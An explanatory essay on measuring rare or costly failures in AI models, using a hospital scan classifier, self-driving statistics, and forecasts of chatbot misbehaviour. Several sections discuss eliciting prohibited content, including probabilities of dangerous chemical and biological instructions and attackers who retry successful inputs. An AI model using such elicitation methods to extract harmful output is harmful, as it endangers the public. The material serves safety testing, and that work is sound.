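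Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score on the researchers' planned statistical test was slightly worse. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were closer for 8. But a tester can't know before release which rates will change that much.

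Replaying did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases over three releases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where they gave no prediction because they had produced no extremist replies from any of the models. Without extremism, the gap narrowed to 9 of 10 versus 7 of 10.

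Williams and colleagues registered a first set of predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered a second set before looking at the results. The table uses the second set, with a later correction to one of the GPT-5.2 rates.

The predicted and observed rates also depend on the same graders, so a close match doesn't prove that either is correct. Even a few false alarms can distort the rates when misbehaviour is rare. If 10 of 100,000 replies are bad, a grader that catches them all but wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest will flag about 20 in total. People would need to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies to correct the rate.

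Outside researchers, who don't have OpenAI's conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of them gave predictions that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were right about the direction of change 64% of the time. A tester could use them to notice a large problem, but not to measure a small improvement.

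Replaying is harder when a model acts as an agent, since its next step may depend on files or websites that have changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had no extra information, a model asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones was wrong in only 11.6% of comparisons. The error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

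The hospital's letters are an easier case because each depends on a single report. Before any patient receives a letter, the hospital can run the model on last month's reports and have doctors grade a random sample from each range of judge scores. After adopting the model, it should have doctors grade a new random sample by the same standard. If the new pass rate is clearly lower, the hospital can check whether the reports have changed or whether the model was run differently in the trial.

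## Deciding whether a model is good enough when failures are rare or costly

We cannot tell from an accuracy of 94% which patients the model gets wrong or what happens to them. Errors differ in severity, since a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy and a missed tumour to a death. An average can also hide a small group of patients for whom the model hardly works, or a failure too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

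### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose three models read the same 10,000 scans, of which 500 are malignant. The last column of the table weights a missed cancer 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

| Model | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 550 | 94% | 3,050 |
| B | 250 | 350 | 94% | 12,850 |
| C | 200 | 100 | 97% | 10,100 |

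A and B are equally accurate, but B misses five times as many cancers. C is the most accurate of the three but does more than three times as much harm as A. Nobody can say exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, but the hospital doesn't need an exact figure. A is better than B if a missed cancer is any worse than a false alarm, and better than C if a missed cancer is more than three times as bad.

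Harm is harder to estimate than accuracy because most of it depends on a few scans. A random sample of 200 will contain about ten malignant ones. If model A detects nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 56% to almost 100%, which includes model C's 60%. Finding 100 malignant scans by random sampling would take about 2,000 labels.

### Groups too small to appear in the sample

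Metal implants can distort MRI images. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have one, and the model misreads 40 of their scans. Those 40 failures lower its overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, far less than the sampling error with 200 labels. A random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including no patient with an implant and a 45% chance of including none of the 40 misread scans.

If the hospital records who has an implant, it can label 30 of those scans separately. It would expect about 12 failures, enough to make the problem obvious. It would then need to weight the overall estimate as it would for any stratified sample. But if it checks 40 combinations of age, sex, scanner and implant, about two of the 95% intervals will miss the true figure by chance.

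It is harder to estimate accuracy for a group nobody has thought of. Searching for failures helps here, because a tester who looks through the scans the model is least confident about may notice that many show implants. The hospital should then test the model on a new random sample of patients with implants, because the failures that raised the suspicion would make the model look less accurate on that group than it is.

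### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital would tolerate a certain failure at most once in 10,000 scans, and the tester finds none in a random sample of n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n scans in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

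p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures on 200 labelled scans, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1.5%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 labelled scans with no failures. At half an hour per scan, labelling them would take 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of a specialist's working time. A single failure among n scans raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 47,000 labelled scans to reach 1 in 10,000.

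A model that only just meets the requirement, with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, has only a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 30,000 scans without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model must fail no more than about once in 285,000 scans, a rate almost 30 times lower than the hospital asked for.

The labels also have to be more accurate than the model. If one in 1,000 of the diagnoses used as labels is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 scans. The test cases must also be independent. Three scans from each of 10,000 patients provide less evidence than scans from 30,000 different patients if whatever causes the model to misread one of a patient's scans also causes it to misread the others.

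### Rates too low to demonstrate

Engineers faced this limit with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

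Removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid this problem. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages of repair. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that make few decisions need much less testing time. For a program with one input a day and tests that take a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A scan classifier is closer to this case but, as they note, the tester has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program.

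Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the limit by asking what a tester should believe after a long run without failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the next m answers are all right, after n right ones, is about

n / (n + m)

After 30,000 correct answers, the chance of another 30,000 without a failure is therefore only one half. For that chance to reach 95%, the model would first have to give 570,000 correct answers. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it is often impossible to show that the most critical software meets its requirements, even if it does.

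Testers usually have some idea of how reliable a program is before they test it, and such evidence can reduce the number of tests they need. Suppose that, based on how a program was built, a tester is 90% sure it fails once in a million uses and sees a 10% chance that a serious fault makes it fail once in 1,000. After 3,000 correct answers, the probability of the serious fault drops to about 0.6%. This conclusion depends on the tester's assumption that no failure rate in between is possible, because a program that fails once in 10,000 uses would usually pass the same 3,000 tests.

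A researcher who had reworked the mileage problem for self-driving cars along these lines reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, that strong claims remain hard to prove. Confidence after a period of safe driving still depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the best-known version of the mileage problem. In 2013, 32,028 people died on American roads over about 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.07 per 100 million miles (Fortune, 2016, reporting on the study). By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover about 280 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. At the time of the study, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

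Proving a modest improvement takes far longer. If the cars' death rate is 20% lower, we would expect about 8.5 deaths in a billion miles instead of 10.7, and chance could easily produce that gap. A test would need more than 10 billion miles to have a good chance of showing the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release.

Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says this is still too few to compare deaths alone. But crashes that cause serious injury or death are about 20 times as common. Human drivers in the same areas have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, which would be about 58 over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo had about three. The upper end of the 95% interval for a count of three is 8.8, so chance can't explain the difference.

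I don't think this overturns Kalra and Paddock's argument. Waymo collected most of the evidence after release, while carrying the public, and the evidence concerns a more common outcome and a reduction of 95% rather than 20%. With few miles, it is still hard to tell whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles, and Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same record.

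The average also hides differences between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police, while Waymo's own figures cover injuries and airbag deployments, so the two are not directly comparable.

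The IIHS researchers had to use judgement even to decide what counted as a failure. They estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes that happened on public roads while various companies' automation was engaged were serious enough to compare with human crash records. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

Waymo's total also combines miles from many versions of its software, because each version alone has driven too few. The result describes the service so far, but it is weaker evidence about next month's software or about driving in snow, which is rare in the cities covered.

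### Weighting local failure rates

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate how often a model will fail in use by combining local tests with data on the inputs it receives. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the chance that the model misclassifies an input from each cell, weight it by the probability that an input in use falls in that cell, and add the results. They also derive a confidence level for the total.

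| Kind of scan | Share in use | Local failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Slightly blurred | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Distorted by an implant | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| Total | | | 0.254% |

Scans with implants are the rarest kind but account for almost 80% of the failures, so the total failure rate is very sensitive to how common they are. If they make up 2% of scans instead of 1%, and the share of clear scans falls by one percentage point, the total rises to 0.454%.

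With small cells, a tester can make many slightly altered copies of one labelled scan and use its label for all of them. This assumes, as metamorphic testing does, that the right answer is the same throughout the cell, and Riccio and Tonella's assessors showed how often altered images break that assumption. The number of cells is also a problem. Even ten features with ten levels each give 10 billion cells, so a hospital with 10,000 scans would have no data for nearly all of them. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated their prototype on simplified case studies, so it is a promising way to organise evidence but not yet a finished method for medical images.

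### Testing dangerous regions more heavily

A tester who suspects that certain conditions cause failures can run most of the tests under those conditions, then weight the results by how often the conditions occur. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle in one of every 1,000 test scenarios, and a car's software reacts too late in 5% of those cases. If the software never fails elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000. The tester would probably see no failures in 2,000 random scenarios, but about 100 if a pedestrian stepped out in all 2,000. The tester could then estimate the overall rate as 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.005%, with a standard error of 0.0005%.

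That precision applies only to the region the tester chose. If another 3,000 tests outside it produce no failures, the failure rate there could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which is 20 times the estimate for the dangerous region. Concentrating the tests means fewer are needed to measure a known danger, but it can't show that there are no other dangers.

Waymo has similarly used simulation to study deaths, which are too rare to measure on the road. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with Waymo's software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The reconstructions can't include crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

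### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that have not yet happened. Their method depends on the fact that a language model, unlike the hospital's classifier, can give different answers to the same input. A request for a dangerous recipe may fail on every attempt in a test and still have a small probability of working, which Jones and colleagues call the request's elicitation probability.

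If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. The method estimates how large the highest per-query probabilities will be among far more queries than the tester can run.

1. Collect a sample of queries, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
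3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the number of queries expected in use, such as one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top one in 100 queries has a p of 0.0045%, so that −ln p is 10, and the top one in 1,000 has a p of 0.091%, so that −ln p is 7. The factor is then 0.7, and the forecast for −ln p is 4.9 (p = 0.74%) for the top one in 10,000 and 3.43 (p = 3.2%) for the top one in 100,000.

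Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

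Across all sizes of test, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A minority of forecasts must therefore have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimates are the worse mistake in a safety test, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

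A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would work more than half the time.

The forecast assumes that the ten worst test queries show how the tail behaves, and that queries after deployment come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues checked it on at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, but a popular chatbot receives far more. I would use the forecast to warn that a failure is likely, not to prove that none will occur.

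### Why an attacker has no stable failure rate

All these methods assume that inputs arrive at their ordinary frequencies, but an attacker can send one successful input repeatedly, like the fraudster in the lender example. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover adversaries who adjust their queries to the model.

The rule of three also applies to attackers. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each attempt may need far fewer. If the developer blocks the successful input, the attacker tries another, so last month's success rate doesn't predict next month's.

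A tester can still measure how well a model resists a specified attack. For example, a team that can see the model's answers but not its neurons might find no input that made the model fail in 40 hours and 100,000 attempts. That result applies only to that amount of effort, and a better-funded attacker may put in more.

### What an accuracy report should contain

Suppose the hospital is considering model A and has paid for 2,000 labels, plus 30 more for patients with implants. Its report could contain these entries.

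| What to state | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version tested |
| Conditions of use | Adults having a first MRI at either site, January to June |
| Standard for a right answer | Biopsy, or the diagnosis after a year |
| How the inputs were chosen | 2,000 patients at random, plus 30 at random from those with implants |
| Accuracy | 94.0% (95% interval 93.0% to 95.0%) |
| Missed cancers | 10 of 100, a sensitivity of 90% (82% to 95%) |
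| False alarms | 110 of 1,900 benign scans |
| Patients with implants | 12 of 30 scans misread, or 40% (23% to 59%) |
| Kinds of failure not seen | Each could still occur in up to 0.15% of scans |
| Failure search | What the testers tried, what they found and which attacks they left out |
| When to test again | After a new scanner or model version, and otherwise after six months |

The hospital should set its requirements before it sees these results, because it is easy to find a reason to accept a model that narrowly misses them. If it required a sensitivity of at least 85%, the evidence is not yet sufficient, because the interval extends down to 82%. The hospital could pay for more labels or accept the model for a narrower use. For example, doctors could read all scans of patients with implants without the model and use it only as a second opinion on the rest.

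Whether a model is good enough also depends on how well the current method works. If the hospital's radiologists now detect 80% of cancers, a model that detects 82% might be worth using, provided its false alarms are tolerable. If they detect 97%, using the model instead would mean missing more cancers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resist attempts to manipulate them, with measures against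 adversarial examples and poisoned training data where appropriate.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or confidence interval, and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. A provider could therefore declare the 94.4% from its own test set, and the article would not explicitly require a figure for the hospital's scanners. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on those two topics as well. A hospital that wants confidence intervals, subgroup results or a local test should require them in its contract.

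These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. For products under the laws in Annex I, including medical devices that need an outside assessment, they start on 2 August 2028.

The amendment changed how Article 15 applies but not its wording. The Commission may limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

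Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the provider starts selling its classifier before August 2028 and doesn't significantly change its design, a private hospital could keep using it for years without a declaration of accuracy under Article 15.
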